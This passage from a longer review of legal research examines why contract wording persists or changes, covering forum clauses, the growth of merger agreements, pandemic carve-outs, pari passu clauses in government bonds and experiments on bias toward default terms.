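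This is the study's strongest evidence, though the method is somewhat biased towards finding that the first draft matters. It can only use deals in which one side's opening pages were nearly identical to those of an earlier contract, and lawyers who copy their opening pages probably copy much of the rest too. The first draft might matter less in a deal that the lawyers wrote largely from scratch.

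The effect also seems to depend on the term. According to Nyarko's summary, Adam Badawi and Elisabeth de Fontenay found that in merger agreements the first draft had more influence on terms that are hard to price, such as the clause that lets a buyer withdraw after a serious setback. A forum clause is also hard to price. They found that the first draft had little influence on break-up fees, which are sums of money that the parties negotiate hard. Lawyers therefore do change drafts, and Nyarko says explicitly that his results don't show mindless copying in most of their work.

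### Rulings that changed the stakes

Between 2011 and 2014 the US Supreme Court changed the law in two ways that affect forum clauses. In *Goodyear v. Brown* and later *Daimler v. Bauman*, it held that people could sue a company in a state over claims unrelated to that state only if the company was "essentially at home" there. Doing regular business there was no longer enough. Another ruling, on the same day as *Goodyear*, made it harder to sue a foreign manufacturer in a state just because its products had ended up there. Then in December 2013, in *Atlantic Marine*, the court told federal judges to enforce forum clauses in all but exceptional cases.

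Nyarko reasons that both changes made the clause more valuable. Companies that wanted to sue in a particular court could no longer count on reaching it without a clause, and companies with a clause could rely on it more. Some law firms published notes advising clients to consider forum clauses for this reason.

He forecast the share of contracts with the clause after a ruling from the quarterly shares before it. The actual share stayed within the forecast range, whether he dated the change to June 2011 or December 2013. He also looked separately at clauses naming a court in a state where neither company was incorporated or had its main office. These should have become especially valuable, since such a court might now refuse the case without a clause. They rose and fell with clauses naming a home court, both before and after the rulings.

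These tests are less convincing than the one on first drafts. The rulings on jurisdiction came from injury cases. They made a forum clause more necessary for companies that wanted to sue in a distant court but less necessary for companies that feared being sued in one, so the two effects could have cancelled out. *Atlantic Marine* is a cleaner test because it made every clause more dependable, but the data end only three years later. Drafters took about fourteen years to correct the pari passu clause in bonds, even though the flaw there was much more obvious.

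Forum clauses also became steadily more common between 2000 and 2016, entirely because more contracts named a court. The forecast includes that trend, so the test measures only whether drafters added the clauses faster after the rulings. Apparently they did not, but a rising trend is hard to reconcile with templates that nobody changes. Either some lawyers were adding the clause for other reasons, or the kinds of contract that companies filed were changing.

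### Whether the silence is a mistake

Leaving out the clause might be a reasonable choice. Nyarko cites a 2013 survey in which 59 per cent of general counsel in utilities, communications and transport said their companies spent less than an hour negotiating dispute clauses, and he puts the cost at no more than $5,000. Suppose one contract in 200 leads to a fight over the forum, and the fight costs $400,000. A clause would then save $2,000 on average, less than the $5,000 it could cost.

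But the results on first drafts suggest that including a forum clause usually takes much less effort than that. If the other side keeps the clause 87 per cent of the time, apparently without much argument, most of the effort is the minute it takes to paste it in. A law firm that added it to a template would only have to do this once for hundreds of deals.

Companies could also leave out a choice-of-court clause to signal trust, since raising the subject of lawsuits may suggest that they expect them. But the same lawyers nearly always include a choice-of-law clause, which raises the same subject. Another possibility is that the companies are based in the same state and would sue there anyway. This may explain why some pairs of companies never include the clause, but not why the same pair includes it when using one law firm and omits it when using another.

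Lawyers whom Nyarko interviewed called omitting a choice-of-court clause "sloppy" and "borderline malpractice", including some who had themselves omitted it. That makes a deliberate choice less likely, although few lawyers would tell an interviewer that a standard protection doesn't matter. He also reports that companies' shares did better when they filed contracts with the clause than when they filed similar ones without it. Investors are unlikely to have been reacting to the clause itself, and careful lawyers probably also work for companies that do other things well, as he more or less concedes. *The (W)hole Story* leaves open whether lawyers overlook the clause or think it isn't worth the trouble, and he cannot tell which from his data. The second explanation would mean that the sticky template does clients little harm.

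In the version he published in 2021, Nyarko puts more weight on another consequence. If companies leave gaps in their contracts, the rules courts use to fill them matter a great deal, even for large companies with expensive lawyers. The Supreme Court last ruled on jurisdiction in a contract case in 1985.

The contracts are also a selected set, because companies have to file only those that are important to investors and outside the ordinary course of business. Nyarko could identify a law firm for only about a fifth of them. He argues that if lawyers are careless with the most valuable deals, they are probably careless with smaller ones too. He may be right about the carelessness, but companies often write routine contracts without outside lawyers. The template would then belong to the company, as it did at ConComp, and the clause could be consistent within each company instead of within each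 law firm.

Governments had reasons to keep the flawed pari passu wording, since investors knew it and a change might look suspicious. Nyarko thinks these reasons don't apply to a missing forum clause, because there is no familiar wording to protect and uncertainty about the forum is itself a risk. That makes forum clauses a better test of plain inattention. However, a missing clause may be easier to overlook than a bad one. Somebody who rereads a contract may notice a strange sentence, but has to know what should be there to notice that it is absent. The review on Jotwell also suggests that people prefer leaving things as they are and judge omissions less harshly than actions. A practitioner with 35 years in international business replied under the review that companies routinely discuss choice-of-law clauses, so findings about forum clauses may not apply to related clauses.

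### Small differences in dispute clauses

Contracts with dispute clauses can still cause trouble, because small differences in wording build up through copying, much as they did in the pari passu clause. *Interpreting Contracts Without Context* (Coyle and Weidemaier, 2017) describes the same drift in arbitration and choice-of-law clauses, which lawyers often copy whole from earlier agreements. A single law firm may end up with several versions, often with no court ruling on whether they differ in meaning, and a lawyer starting a new contract has neither the time nor a good basis for choosing among them.

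Time limits for lawsuits are a good example. Suppose Harrow and Pell's contract says that New York law governs, but names no forum. New York allows six years to sue for breach of contract. Harrow sues after five years in a state that allows four. If "New York law" includes New York's time limit, the claim can go ahead; otherwise it is too late. In 2010 New York's highest court held that an ordinary choice-of-law clause does not bring in the state's time limits, because they are procedural. A few extra words would include them. Nyarko reports that John Coyle concluded from 50 interviews that the vast majority of lawyers would want their clause to cover time limits, but found language adopting New York's procedural law in only 2 per cent of the corporate bond contracts he examined. Most of those contracts also lacked a forum clause, which would have settled whose procedure applied.

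In such a dispute, courts usually try to work out what the parties meant from earlier drafts or from what people said in the negotiations. This fails if the lawyers copied the clause without thinking about it, because there was no intended meaning. A judge may then read meaning into an accidental difference, as the New York courts did with the word "payment" in Argentina's bonds.

Coyle and Weidemaier consider what else a judge could use, including evidence about how lawyers produce and select contracts and whether the market prices versions of a clause differently. They have most hope for surveys that ask people in the market what they would want a clause to mean. Contract law doesn't forbid such evidence, but lawyers rarely offer it. Coyle and Weidemaier attribute this to litigation habits, which can be as standardised and slow to change as drafting habits.

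## Merger agreements and consumer terms tracked over the years

In the mid-1990s, only about a fifth of agreements to buy a listed American company for cash had a forum clause, the term that so many of the contracts in Nyarko's collection lacked. By the early 2010s, nearly all such merger agreements had one. *Why Have M&A Contracts Grown?* (Coates, 2016) examines what else lawyers added to these agreements over twenty years, and why. Coates had negotiated more than 50 large mergers before he became a law professor, so he knew the work firsthand but may also have been inclined to defend it.

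### Why merger agreements have grown

A merger agreement sets the price at which one company buys another, but much of its text covers the period between signing and completion, when shareholders vote and competition authorities review the deal. This period averaged about three months in Coates's sample. The agreement has to specify what each side must do in the meantime and when either may withdraw.

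Coates studied 564 similar deals from 1994 to 2014, all cash bids of over $100 million by American buyers for American public companies outside heavily regulated industries. Because the deals are alike, changes in the agreements are less likely to come from changes in the mix of deals. The average agreement grew from 16,994 words in 1994 to 44,730 in 2014. Sentences also became longer and harder to read, and their score on a standard reading scale, which roughly corresponds to years of schooling, rose from about 20 to about 30. That rise would mean about 26 more words per sentence if word length had stayed the same.

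One possible reason the contracts grew is padding. Clients can see that their lawyers are working hard but can't easily judge the quality of the work, so lawyers have an incentive to add words. Coates reasoned that padding would build up steadily throughout the contract without adding anything new, whereas lawyers responding to events would add new content at different times and in different places. Total length rose steadily, by about 1,200 words a year, which is consistent with padding. But many bursts of new content at different dates can also add up to steady growth, so he had to look at the individual terms.

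He compared 50 agreements from 1994 to 1997 with 50 from 2011 to 2014. Sections that were new or much more common in the later group averaged 8,591 words, or 20.7 per cent of the later agreements. His abstract describes this as about 20 per cent of the growth, but average length rose by about 27,700 words over the whole period, so 8,591 words would be nearer 31 per cent of the growth. He calls his figure a lower bound because he left out some other new terms, but he says that most of the growth remains unexplained.

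New legal risks account for only part of those 8,591 words. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on company accounts, the share of agreements stating that the seller had proper systems for controlling what it disclosed rose from zero in the early agreements to 83 per cent in the later ones. Statements that the seller had not bribed officials went from 3 to 38 per cent as prosecutions for foreign bribery increased. Terms on how the two companies would handle lawsuits by the seller's shareholders went from 21 to 75 per cent after such lawsuits became almost routine.

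The new statements may add little legal protection. Coates concedes that merger agreements already included a general promise that the seller had obeyed the law, and a buyer who discovered a serious breach could refuse to complete the deal under either wording. He thinks the specific statements are useful because the seller's executives usually have to certify them, so a statement about bribery leads them to check for bribery.

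### Money, disputes and a new kind of option

Other new terms replaced old ones. A financing condition, which lets the buyer withdraw if it can't raise the money, appeared in 67 per cent of the early agreements and none of the later ones. In buyouts by investment funds, it appeared in 80 per cent of agreements before 2005, 33 per cent in 2005 and 3 per cent afterwards. Funds had begun to drop it to compete with corporate buyers, and it did not return after the financial crisis, when sellers were in a much weaker position. Instead, buyers increasingly agreed to pay a fixed sum, known as a reverse termination fee, if the deal failed.

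Once the buyer and seller shared the financing risk, they had to spell out who would do what to raise the money. In Coates's examples, these terms took 358 words in 1997 and 2,802 in 2013. This shows why length is hard to interpret. A long set of terms replaced a short clause because the earlier agreements had left most of the risk with the seller and needed little explanation.

Coates worked on scores of deals in the 1990s, and none led to a lawsuit between buyer and seller. In the 2000s, several large deals collapsed in court. Waivers of jury trial went from 5 per cent of agreements to over 98 per cent, and forum clauses from 21 per cent to over 98 per cent. He finds it harder to explain why lawyers, himself included, had left these clauses out before. One possibility is that buyer and seller had no obvious neutral court until Delaware's judges and lawyers began to promote theirs. Lawyers'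 experience may also matter. *Managing Disputes Through Contract* (Coates 2012) found, in an earlier sample from 2007 and 2008, that dispute terms varied strongly with the experience of the law firms.

Some new terms were inventions, such as the top-up option, which some sellers gave buyers from 1999. It let a buyer purchase enough new shares from the company to reach 90 per cent ownership. A buyer that makes an offer directly to shareholders can finish the purchase quickly at that level, but otherwise needs a slow shareholder vote. Among deals that began with such an offer, the option appeared in none from 1994 to 1998, 19 per cent from 1999 to 2003, and 73 per cent from 2004 to 2008. Deals with the option took 56 days on average, compared with 71 for similar offers without it. Coates acknowledges that buyers may have used it mainly in deals that would have gone quickly anyway.

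The top-up option then grew from under 250 words in a typical early example to about three times that length in 2007, and by 2012 it had grown by another half. Most of the additions settled real questions, such as how to count shares the company had promised to employees, but a few did not. For example, it makes no difference whether a seller "irrevocably grants" an option or grants an "irrevocable" one, and Coates counts this sort of change as padding.

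### Tracing each agreement to its source

Anderson and Manns judge the same twenty years much more harshly. For *The Inefficient Evolution of Merger Agreements* (2016), they collected 12,407 merger agreements and used a program to compare every pair, about 77 million comparisons. For each pair, the program counted the words that would have to be inserted or deleted to turn one text into the other, much as plagiarism-detection software does. Two agreements picked at random were about 20 per cent similar. When an agreement was much closer than that to an earlier one, they treated the earlier one as its template, which lawyers call a precedent.

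Lawyers seemed to choose precedents for their familiarity. In 1,488 of 2,791 cases, the buyer's law firm had also represented the buyer in the precedent deal. Only about a third of precedents came from the same industry as the new deal. The typical precedent was about 14 months old.

The lawyers then changed much of the precedent. Agreements most often shared about half their text with it, and the median number of words inserted or deleted was 21,866, in documents that were typically 27,000 words long. These changes accumulated, so after ten generations of copying, an agreement was hardly more similar to its ancestor than to one picked at random. The American Bar Association's model merger agreement, which hundreds of lawyers worked on for over 15 years, seems to have been the basis for almost none of the agreements. Only one in the collection was more than 50 per cent similar to it.

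Anderson and Manns call this "editorial churning" and say that much of it appears to be cosmetic. But they did not sort the changes into cosmetic and substantive ones, so their figure for rewritten text doesn't measure how much of the rewriting was pointless. Their program counts edits regardless of meaning. It counts two edits, a deletion and an insertion, when a lawyer changes "shall promptly notify the buyer" to "shall notify the buyer promptly", but only one when she changes "shall not sell" to "shall sell", though the clause now requires the opposite.

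Coates has several other objections to the method. Lawyers often combine two documents, for example by taking most of an agreement from one deal and the section on price from another. A comparison with a single precedent then treats the whole price section as newly written, even though it was copied unchanged. He also complains that Anderson and Manns ignore the growth in length. But at 1,200 words a year, an agreement would gain only about 1,400 words on a 14-month-old precedent. Even if lawyers added several times that much and deleted the excess, growth would explain only a modest part of nearly 22,000 edits.

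Returning clients provide the best evidence that some of the rewriting is avoidable. When the same buyer made another acquisition, the new agreement was generally over 70 per cent similar to the old one. Anderson and Manns infer that the heavier editing elsewhere was unnecessary. But a returning buyer probably wants similar terms each time, so its lawyers have less reason to change them. Unnecessary editing therefore can't explain all of the gap in similarity, about 20 percentage points, between returning buyers and the rest.

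Both accounts could be right about different parts of the same document. Lawyers could add a sensible term on bribery while rearranging the sentences around it for no good reason. Coates was likely to find reasons because he started from particular clauses and asked what they were for, while Anderson and Manns, who measured all the text but read little of it, were likely to find change without reasons.

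### Gradual change and bursts

*Contractual Evolution* (Jennejohn, Nyarko and Talley, 2022) examines whether lawyers who respond to events do so all at once. In its model, lawyers negotiate one deal after another and decide each time whether to include a new term. Some share of deals would benefit from the term, but nobody knows how large that share is. Each lawyer has a starting belief, an imperfect idea of whether the term suits the present deal, and experience from previous deals.

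Suppose an event suddenly makes the term useful in many more deals. Use of the term climbs gradually if lawyers have to discover this from deal to deal, but if they can all see the change directly, use jumps at once and then keeps climbing. A reliable published survey of what other lawyers do also causes a sudden rise, while a misleading one delays adoption until lawyers learn from their own deals that it was wrong.

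In these simulations, the new term can spread to deals that don't need it, because lawyers start following what has become normal and pay less attention to the particular deal. If 70 deals in 100 would benefit from the term but every lawyer includes it, the other 30 agreements contain it for no reason connected with the deal. This can happen even if no lawyer is lazy or greedy, because copying others is often a reasonable way to use their experience.

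Jennejohn and colleagues then compared the model's patterns with 2,141 merger agreements from 2000 to mid-2020 that they had labelled by hand. Some terms followed one pattern and some another, and a single term could combine patterns when a shock upset existing practice. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, not a test of the model. Coates's figures also show both patterns. Financing conditions nearly vanished within about two years, while top-up options spread slowly for about five years before becoming standard.

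Contract terms seem to change faster when fewer people have to agree. Jennejohn and colleagues cite a comparison by Choi, Scott and Gulati of two markets hit by the same shock. Lawyers who handled purchases of private companies, a fairly small group, began using a new term almost immediately, while the change in corporate bonds was much more gradual.

### Pandemics and the material adverse effect clause

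The clause that lets a buyer withdraw after a "material adverse effect" shows how an event gets into standard wording. It first defines the term almost circularly, as any event that has had, or could reasonably be expected to have, a material adverse effect on the company being bought. It then lists exceptions, which lawyers call carve-outs. If the list includes recessions, the buyer can't withdraw because of one. The exceptions often have their own exceptions, so that a recession still counts if it hurts this company much more than its competitors.

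Suppose a larger company has agreed to buy Pell, the software developer, and a recession then halves Pell's orders. If the agreement has a carve-out for recessions, the buyer must still complete the purchase. But the buyer may be able to withdraw if Pell's competitors have lost only a tenth of their orders.

The material adverse change clause rarely lets a buyer out of a merger. In a 2001 case about the meat company IBP, a Delaware court required a buyer to make a strong showing before it could rely on the clause, and that court did not side with a buyer until 2018. Drafters still kept adding to the clause's list of exceptions. Early versions did not mention national security risks, but almost all versions now mention terrorism.

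Hardly any of the agreements that Jennejohn and colleagues examined had a carve-out mentioning a pandemic, disease or public-health crisis before the H1N1 influenza outbreak of 2009. A growing number did afterwards. The rise steepened towards the end of 2019 and through the first half of 2020, when the wording appeared in over a third of deals. Jennejohn and colleagues point out that there was no sudden jump and interpret the curve as lawyers learning from each other's deals. But their data stop a few months into the Covid-19 pandemic. Practitioners say almost every merger agreement since has mentioned pandemics, and if so, a longer series might look much more like a sudden jump.

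A 2020 dispute between the French luxury group LVMH and the jeweller Tiffany showed how expensive it could be to leave pandemics out of a merger agreement. LVMH had agreed in November 2019 to buy Tiffany for $16.2 billion. When the pandemic closed shops, LVMH said that Tiffany had suffered a material adverse effect. The agreement had carve-outs for natural and political disasters but none for public health. Tiffany argued that the existing carve-outs covered the pandemic. LVMH replied that such a careful list made it more likely that the parties had left pandemics out on purpose. They settled before a court could decide, and Tiffany accepted about half a billion dollars less.

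A detailed list therefore gives lawyers a reason to keep adding to it. Once they have named earthquakes and wars, an opponent can argue that anything missing was left out deliberately, so they add each new danger as it becomes famous. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Mythical Adverse Effect* (2023) reports that the average definition of a material adverse effect nearly tripled in length over two decades, and these additions may be part of the reason. It argues that the effort is wasteful because, under Delaware law, a standard clause would give both sides the same benefits without the long negotiations. A broad exception for events beyond the seller's control would at least have avoided the argument about what the list left out.

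### Software licences

Consumers don't negotiate software terms, and hardly any read them. One study of more than 45,000 internet users found that about 0.01 per cent looked at the standard terms. Software companies therefore face little pressure from customers to change their wording.

In *Set in Stone?* (2013), Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and Robert Taylor found that licences for the same kind of mass-market software changed considerably between 2003 and 2010. According to Coates, new, large and growing companies changed their terms more often, and the effect was clearest in companies with a full-time lawyer on staff. The average licence grew from 1,517 to 1,938 words without its sentences becoming harder to read. Coates dates the second figure to 2007, but the growth rate he reports, about 3.5 per cent a year, fits 2010.

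These licences changed without the meetings and model clauses that bond lawyers needed. A software company owns its licence, uses it for every customer and can change it without asking anyone. The company makes so many sales that a change that helps it a little in each one is worth a lawyer's time. It also has an incentive to change terms in its own favour, but the word counts don't show whether it did, because a new paragraph might give customers a refund or take one away.

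### Remedies, precautions and text nobody chose

The studies of merger agreements and licences mix together three kinds of added text. Some fixes a problem that drafters have already met, such as the terms on who must help to raise the money. Some guards against a rare but costly event, such as a pandemic. Some was chosen by nobody, and was carried over from a precedent or accumulated as lawyers rearranged the text.

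Text comparison is most useful for finding remedies, because a remedy should appear soon after a problem and deal with the same subject. Coates could match new statements about disclosure controls to a law with a known date, and some of them use the law's wording. But a matching date does not show that the remedy worked. To show that, a researcher needs evidence of results, as Coates had for the top-up option, and preferably a comparison with similar deals that lacked the term.

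Precautions are harder to identify because they also tend to follow a dramatic event. The first two waves of pandemic carve-outs each came after an outbreak. The text shows how quickly lawyers added the words, but not how likely they thought another pandemic was or whether the deal was particularly exposed to one. One check would be whether airlines and hotels adopted the wording before software companies did. If every industry adopted it at the same rate, lawyers were probably following each other.

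Tracing precedents is the right way to identify contract text that nobody chose, because it can show that a phrase came from an earlier deal and passed unchanged through ten others. A leftover detail that makes sense only in the earlier deal is strong evidence that nobody reread the text. An ordinary phrase that survives unchanged is much weaker evidence, because a lawyer may have considered it and decided to keep it. Heavy editing is also ambiguous, because a lawyer may rewrite a clause for style without asking whether the contract needs it.

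The reason for including the same wording can also change over time. In 2015 a pandemic carve-out was a precaution, and in the summer of 2020 it dealt with a problem that both sides could see. A lawyer who copies it in 2035 may have no opinion about it, but a program that compares the clause across the three agreements will find no difference in the wording.

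## Why flawed wording stays: what drafters say and what experiments show

Some researchers have studied why flawed wording survives by interviewing the lawyers who kept it. Others have asked law students to advise an invented client and observed how the students valued contract terms. Most of the explanations they tested come from economists and law professors, and under several of them, keeping a poor clause is a sensible decision.

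### What familiar wording is worth

A contract term can be useful simply because many other firms use it. Kahan and Klausner's *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting* (1996) divides this usefulness into two parts. Learning benefits come from past use, because courts have already ruled on the term and lawyers know how to handle it. Network benefits come from other firms using the term while the contract is running, because their disputes may produce more rulings and investment analysts will find the contract easier to price.

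The law professor Russell Korobkin (1998) explains in *Inertia and Preference in Contract Negotiation* that a firm should keep a worse term when its familiarity is worth more than the improvement. Suppose a clearer liability cap would save Pell, the software developer, £3,000 over the life of a contract, but the familiarity of the old wording is worth £4,000. Pell should then keep the old cap. A developer that would save £10,000 because its contracts are bigger should change it. On this theory, the firms with most at stake should change their terms first, and governments that had recently defaulted were indeed quicker than others to add notes about their pari passu clause.

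Two other law professors, Mark Lemley and David McGowan, doubt that the benefits are large. Korobkin reports their argument that a specific term needs little interpretation, while an open-ended one remains uncertain even after a court has ruled on it. Courts also don't often rule on terms, even common ones. Korobkin adds that once many firms use a term, one more user makes hardly any difference, so two fairly common versions should be about equally convenient.

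The theory fits the pari passu clause poorly. The rulings on the clause were the problem, so lawyers had no helpful ones to preserve. Three versions of the clause were also in wide use at the same time. Nyarko pointed out that the theory does not apply to a missing forum clause either. The theory may work better for a term like the definition of a material adverse effect, on which Delaware's courts have ruled several times.

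### The risks of going first

Even if every firm would prefer a better clause, each may want another to adopt it first. One reason is a collective action problem described by Scott and colleagues, in which each party worries that the market will see a change nobody else has made as a bad sign. This fear is difficult to test, because if it stops everyone, nobody finds out whether it was justified.

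The other reason is that rivals can copy an improvement for free. Suppose a law firm spends 50 hours on a better clause, at a cost of $40,000, and uses it in ten deals, each of which gains $2,000. If the firm's clients have to pay for the work, they are $20,000 worse off. Other firms then copy the clause into 200 more deals, which gain $400,000 in total. No single firm has a good reason to write the clause, even though the combined gains far exceed its cost.

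This should hold back expensive improvements but not cheap ones. Yet bond lawyers agreed on long new voting clauses well before they deleted a few words from the pari passu clause. Merger lawyers also invented the top-up option even though anyone could read it in the public filings. An innovator may earn a reputation instead of a fee, and *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* explores why lawyers respect the few who depart from common practice. But in *Securities lawyers and sticky contracts*, a review of the book for Legal Business, Richard Moorhead, a professor of law and professional ethics, reports that lawyers also seem reluctant to claim credit for innovations that work, and that firms subtly discipline junior lawyers who suggest changes.

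Lawyers also have a personal reason to be cautious about changing terms. Kahan and Klausner note that clients are less likely to criticise or sue a lawyer over a problem with a common term than over one with an unusual term. When a common term fails, other firms have made the same mistake, so the client has less reason to blame their own lawyer.

### What two hundred lawyers said

For *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, Gulati and Scott interviewed more than 200 lawyers who worked on government debt in New York, London, Frankfurt and Paris, and compared their answers with over a thousand contracts. They told the lawyers that most people thought the Brussels court had misread the pari passu clause, and asked why nobody had changed the clause to prevent another misreading.

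They concluded that no existing theory explained what they found, including theories based on the benefits of standard wording and those based on the economic and psychological obstacles to writing something new. They blamed the way large law firms work. The firms need many deals to stay profitable, which creates conflicts of interest that individual drafters mostly do not see.

The title comes from a lawyer who described his firm's drafting software. A junior associate enters the type of borrower, the type of bond and which side the firm represents, and has a contract three and a half minutes later. He said that nobody could attend closely to minute details and stay competitive. A mid-level associate admitted, "Most of what we mark up and send round, we don't understand at all." One partner complained that associates cost so much that the firm had to bill for nearly all their time, leaving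 no time to train them.

Moorhead finds this last argument rather self-serving. He writes that if the partners had held a class on the pari passu clause, they would have had little to say, because they did not understand it either.

A bigger difficulty with this explanation is that the same firms, under the same pressure, wrote the voting clauses after 2001 and dropped the risky pari passu wording after 2014. Lack of time explains missing a flaw better than it explains leaving the flaw in place for years after a court has pointed it out. Merger lawyers also have to keep up with their rivals, yet they rewrite thousands of words in every deal. Pressure probably matters most where a firm sells many nearly identical contracts and clients pay for speed.

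The lawyers' answers are also limited in a way that more interviews would not fix. The lawyers were explaining why they had done nothing about a known problem, and it is easier to say "my firm gives me no time" than "I didn't think about it."

### Stories about the clause's origin

The most senior lawyers, about two dozen men between their late fifties and early seventies, mostly ignored the question and talked about where the pari passu clause had come from. One compared the search for its origin to the search for the Holy Grail. In *Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu*, Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati (2010) checked the lawyers' stories against documents from more than 1,300 government bonds sold between 1823 and 2010.

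In the second most common story, lawyers admitted a mistake. When governments went back to selling bonds in the late 1980s, after years of borrowing from banks, lawyers supposedly had no recent model and copied the clause from company bonds without thinking. But the clause was already in 48 of the 58 unsecured government bonds that the researchers found from the 1960s and 1970s. Several of the law firms that handled the new bonds had worked on those earlier ones and would have had them on file.

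The same dates rule out the story that small banks, angry about their losses on government loans in the 1980s, demanded the clause to protect themselves.

The most popular explanation was that the clause stopped governments from promising particular revenues, such as customs duties, to new lenders. Governments did make such promises, and 164 of the 372 bonds issued before the end of the Second World War pledged some asset or income. But a separate clause already restricted these pledges. If lenders had wanted the two clauses to work together, we would expect both to appear in the same bonds, but only one unsecured bond from that period had both.

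Others linked the clause to gunboat diplomacy, when creditor countries sometimes took over a defaulter's customs houses and could have shared out the proceeds by rank. But the early users of the clause include Tokyo, St Petersburg and the United Kingdom, which creditors were unlikely to put into receivership.

Buchheit's account fit the evidence best. He and a colleague, Jeremiah Pam, had argued that the clause appeared only in secured loans until the 1970s. Of the 30 bonds that had it before the end of the Second World War, 24 were at least arguably secured. But an unsecured Cape of Good Hope bond included the clause in 1899, and it was routine in unsecured bonds by the 1960s.

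So the experts were mostly wrong about the history of their own clause. More surprisingly, Weidemaier and colleagues think the lawyers were better at their jobs than their stories suggest, because the wording changed after the clause arrived. From the 1990s, more and more bonds used versions that made it easier for a creditor to demand proportional payment, which the researchers took as a sign that lawyers were adapting the clause to its users.

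Scott and Gulati later changed their minds and, in their work with Choi, treated the same variations as accidents. A detail in the earlier article fits the later view better. In 2005 a committee of eminent British lawyers said that the exception for mandatory law made no sense in government bonds. In the five years before the committee's report, 37 per cent of the borrowers in the sample used the exception, and in the five years after it, 44 per cent did. If drafters had chosen the words for a purpose, we would expect someone to have answered the committee or reworded the exception to meet its objection. It seems more likely that drafters had not read the report, or had read it and kept the old wording anyway.

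### Preferring whatever happens if you do nothing

Students have no experience of copying bond contracts, so researchers can use them to test whether people favour existing terms even when habit, time pressure and drafting costs play no part. Korobkin (1998) did this with 151 students near the end of their first year at the University of Illinois law school. They played the lawyer for NextDay, an invented delivery company negotiating with a catalogue business. For each disputed term, Korobkin told some students that it was the default rule, which the law applies if a contract does not say otherwise, and told others that the opposite term was the default.

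In one scenario, NextDay could be liable for all the damage caused by a late delivery (full liability) or only for damage it could reasonably have foreseen (limited liability). The company's accountants estimated that full liability would probably cost it up to $10 more per package. In one group, limited liability was the default, and 26 students named the lowest extra price per package that NextDay should accept for giving it up. In the other, full liability was the default, and 28 students named the biggest discount that NextDay should offer to get limited liability. Both groups priced the same difference, so their averages should have been about the same, but the first group's was $6.96 and the second's was $4.46.

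Korobkin then estimated how many deals the bias would prevent. He matched each student's minimum price with each student's maximum payment, once under each default rule, which gave 1,456 imaginary negotiations. Without a bias, about half should have ended in an agreement to change the default, but 432 did, or just under 30 per cent. The calculation assumes that the catalogue company's lawyers would be as biased as NextDay's, which he did not measure.

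The gap was wider in a second scenario, about whether NextDay would be excused from the contract if an unforeseen event made its work impracticable. Students wanted about $188,000 to give up the excuse when it was the default, but would pay only about $56,000 to add it when it was not. This time they had no cost estimate, which probably let the default influence them more.

The design excludes several ordinary explanations. Korobkin gave the students the exact alternative wording, so nobody had to draft anything, and everyone had to value the term whatever they decided. He told them to state their real limit rather than an opening bid, and he dropped four students whose answers showed they had misunderstood.

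An earlier experiment had found no such bias. Stewart Schwab had teams of students negotiate a labour contract that might or might not let management move work to non-union plants. The teams agreed to a relocation clause 57.4 per cent of the time when the law favoured relocation and 51.9 per cent when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Schwab had told the students exactly how many points each outcome was worth, and Korobkin suspected that this certainty had removed the bias.

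His follow-up experiments support this. When people knew for certain what each choice would lead to, their preference for the default disappeared. Korobkin attributes the preference to regret, because people blame themselves more for a bad result they caused by acting than for one they allowed by doing nothing. If the results are certain, there is nothing to regret later. He also found that subjects could favour an uncommon default and disfavour a common one, depending on which term would take effect if they did nothing. The benefits of familiar wording can't easily explain this, and it suggests that people should favour a term in the other side's draft as they would a legal default. Nyarko's finding that lawyers mostly accept the draft they receive, with or without a forum clause, is consistent with this.

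Later evidence is related but does not repeat the experiment. Sunstein (2002), in *Switching the Default Rule*, found that law students surveyed valued holiday time more highly when the default rule already gave it to them. Korobkin cites two American states that let drivers choose between cheap car insurance with limited rights to sue and a more expensive policy with fuller rights. New Jersey made the cheap policy the default and Pennsylvania the expensive one, and in each state a large majority ended up with the default. These drivers were spending their own money, though some may never have looked at the alternative.

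Korobkin's subjects were first-year students answering a fifteen-minute survey, with no client to lose and no counterparty, so they may have behaved differently from bond lawyers. Experience might weaken the bias, or strengthen it by giving lawyers more to regret. Korobkin also made every student look at the term and put a price on it, so the experiment cannot measure how often lawyers overlook a clause in practice. It does show that flawed wording can survive being noticed, which is relevant to the pari passu clause because so many lawyers had noticed it.

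### Flaws that help one side

Some flawed wording stays because the person best placed to remove it doesn't want to. Scott and colleagues found that government bond contracts from 2020 to 2022 contained, on average, nine of the 17 kinds of irregular wording on their list. When they asked 31 experienced lawyers where the flaws came from, the lawyers gave conflicting answers. Some said that lawyers negotiated such changes carefully, and others said there was no time to negotiate wording. Some called the flaws inexplicable mistakes, while others thought the market worked well.

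They attribute this to a division among the lawyers who work on these bonds. A small group of "gurus" handles both sales and renegotiations after a default, so its members know which words matter in a crisis. A much larger group of "novices", who may be senior partners with long experience of company bonds, handles only sales.

One flaw that looks like a guru's work is in a Zambian bond from 2012. Bonds usually let a trustee, who acts for the bondholders, correct obvious errors without asking them. The Zambian bond gives this power to the government and its paying agent, and also lets them make any other change that "in the sole opinion of the Issuer" does not seriously harm bondholders. Read literally, this wording would let the government cut the interest rate and declare that it saw no harm. Scott and colleagues think the wording is too specific to be a slip.

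The clause on defaults elsewhere looks more like a novice's mistake. It lets bondholders demand early repayment if the government fails to pay its other debts. It normally covers only foreign debts, but in some contracts it covers all debts, including the wages of local officials, so paying those wages late could trigger it. The broader wording is bad for the government and most bondholders, but useful to a creditor who wants to block a settlement.

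If this account is right, experienced lawyers working for governments should remove mistakes that hurt their clients and leave those that help. In results they call preliminary, Scott and colleagues found that flaws favouring governments were widespread and persistent, and that drafting mistakes became less common as more lawyers gained experience of defaults. But they judged which flaws were deliberate partly by asking who gained from them, so the finding that such flaws last depends partly on how they sorted them. A lawyer who has quietly improved a client's position is also unlikely to say so in an interview, even an anonymous one.

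Firms that deal with each other repeatedly have less room for such tricks, but bondholders are mostly anonymous, and the banks that negotiate for them mainly want to complete the sale.

### When a flawed clause is good enough

There is still a decent case for leaving imperfect wording alone. Parties may do best to stop once a contract is satisfactory, because they could miss a better opportunity while they improve it. Several lawyers told Scott and colleagues that the chance to sell a bond on good terms is often brief. If interest rates rise by a twentieth of a percentage point while the lawyers argue about a clause, a government borrowing $1 billion will pay $500,000 more every year, which is more than almost any clause is worth.

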